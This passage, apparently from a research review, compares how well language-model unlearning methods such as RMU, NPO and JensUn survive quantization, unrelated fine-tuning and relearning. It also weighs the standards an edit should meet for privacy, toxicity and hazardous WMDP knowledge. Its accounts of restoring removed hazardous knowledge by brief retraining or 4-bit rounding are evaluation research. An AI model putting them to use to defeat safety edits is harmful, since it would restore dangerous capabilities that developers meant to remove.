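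| Answers remembered (%) | After unlearning | After training on unrelated data | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| RMU | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

GradDiff had clearly suppressed the answers, since training on unrelated data can't teach names and dates from the Cod Wars. JensUn is harder to classify because it teaches the model to refuse, which sounds like suppression, yet the facts mostly stayed hidden. When Singh and colleagues retrained the model on two of the five forgotten topics, it recovered 5% of the answers on the other three after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. How well forgetting survives retraining seems to depend on more than whether a method deletes or suppresses the answers.

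*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve methods on WMDP, a four-option multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. The main experiments used Llama 3 8B. For a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, the paper gives figures for RMU and for NPO, the milder form of gradient ascent.

| Correct answers (%) | NPO | RMU |
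|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 36 | 32 |
| After training on school mathematics | 60 | 32 |
| After training on sentence pairs (MNLI) | 70 | 35 |
| After training on film reviews (SST-2) | 53 | 36 |
| After training on the forget set | 69 | 79 |

Unrelated training barely affected RMU's unlearning, but training on the forget set reversed nearly all of it. In the paper's standard setup, that training took 100 steps with four passages each, which seems far too little to teach a subject from scratch. The NPO model recovered even when trained on film reviews. It had also scored zero on school mathematics after unlearning, so the edit had probably damaged its general ability to answer questions, and training on any coherent text may have repaired that ability. The NPO model in the main experiments also answered an open question with a meaningless repeated string, so its low accuracy is weak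 evidence that it had forgotten the subject.

### Reduced-precision results for other unlearning methods

Wang and colleagues report that, on the news articles in MUSE, unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the forget set at full precision and about 54% after 4-bit rounding. Rounding often raised scores on the retain set as well. With one version of NPO, it undid much of the edit, including the damage to retained knowledge, as the score on forgotten material rose from 36.6 to 53.7 and the score on retained material rose from 33.3 to 48.8.

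*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tests a retrained model at 4 bits, a control that most of these comparisons lack. After rounding, the retrained model's verbatim recall of the news articles fell by 0.2 points to 20.1, and its score on questions about them rose by 2.8 points to 35.4. A model that has forgotten the articles should show similarly small changes and end near these scores. The model unlearned with the paper's method gained 9.4 points on the questions but reached only 28.8, below the retrained model, so a rise alone doesn't show that unlearning failed.

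Whether unlearning fails also depends on the material. Fan and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding raised NPO's score on questions about the Harry Potter novels from 2.1 to 30.3, but left its WMDP accuracy at 28%. With RMU, rounding lowered the score on the novels from 24.4 to 8.2, but this isn't good evidence of better forgetting because the score on retained material also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8.

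The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, matters too. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran NPO with four optimizers in *Downgrade to Upgrade*. The edited models behaved similarly at full precision, but those trained with heavily rounded gradients retained more of their forgetting when quantized to 4 bits. A task vector's durability could likewise depend on whether AdamW or a cruder optimizer produced it.

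### Comparing the edited model with a retrained one

Training involves chance, so retraining can produce a range of models. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, use a standard definition that allows for this. If M is the edited model and A the retrained one, then for every set T of possible models,

e^(−ε)(Pr[A ∈ T] − δ) ≤ Pr[M ∈ T] ≤ e^ε Pr[A ∈ T] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome is more than about 10% more likely under one procedure than the other. When both are zero, forgetting is exact. No one has shown that plain subtraction meets this definition for any useful values of ε and δ.

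Even when an unlearned model closely matches one retrained without the forgotten data, the two can differ on slightly changed inputs. Hsu and colleagues altered forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures by amounts too small to notice, and looked for cases where the unlearned model still recognised the picture but the retrained one didn't. More than 7% of the forgotten pictures showed such residual knowledge. Two retrained models would also disagree on some pictures, so this figure should be compared with their rate of disagreement. The paper also proves that disagreement somewhere near a picture is hard to avoid, though the proof assumes that the two models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs.

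Subtracted models have failed this comparison by forgetting either too little or too much. On MUSE, the model retained almost all of the novels, while CLIP's accuracy on handwritten digits fell far below chance. UNMERGE did better in its one test on TOFU.

### Which standard an edit should meet

Singh and colleagues read laws such as the GDPR as requiring that nobody be able to recover the information at all. By this strict standard, an edit fails if anyone can recover it by any route, however well the edit works in ordinary use.

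Pham and colleagues set a different goal for unsafe pictures. They doubt that a model should match one that never saw such material, because a capable model could still produce it by combining other things it knows. They ask instead how complex an input has to be before the unwanted content appears with more than a chosen probability ε:

the smallest L for which max P(G(p) ∈ U) > ε, over all inputs p of complexity L

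Here G(p) is the picture the model generates for input p, U is the set of unwanted pictures, and L could be the length of the prompt. A larger L is better, even if the model still stores the concept.

The two positions suit different uses. Someone who wants a model to be less toxic or less flattering needs the habit to stay away, with little damage to anything else. To check this, they would test the model on new prompts and on control tasks close to the habit, and test it after changes it will undergo anyway, such as rounding and fine-tuning for customers. What a model had unlearned through NPO came back after training on sentence pairs, which shows that an edit can come undone without anyone trying to reverse it. The task-vector experiments on toxicity in GPT-2 and OPT cover new prompts and fluency but neither rounding nor later training. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based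 Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether toxicity returns after relearning and after prompts designed to bring it back. Relearning matters less if the company keeps the weights to itself and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model.

Deleting personal data requires more. The edited model should match a model retrained without the data in its outputs and privacy test results, and it should take as long as the retrained model to relearn the data. It should also not reveal the data when tested with a search for revealing inputs that works at least as well as the obvious prompt.

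For dangerous knowledge, matching a retrained model may not be enough, because a model trained without the dangerous texts might still work out some of their content from ordinary science. The useful measurement is how much data, skill and computing someone needs to restore the knowledge, compared with what they would need to teach it to a model that never had it. If 100 training steps can restore it, the edit offers little protection once the edited weights are public. The edit offers no protection if the original model is already public, because anyone can download that model instead.
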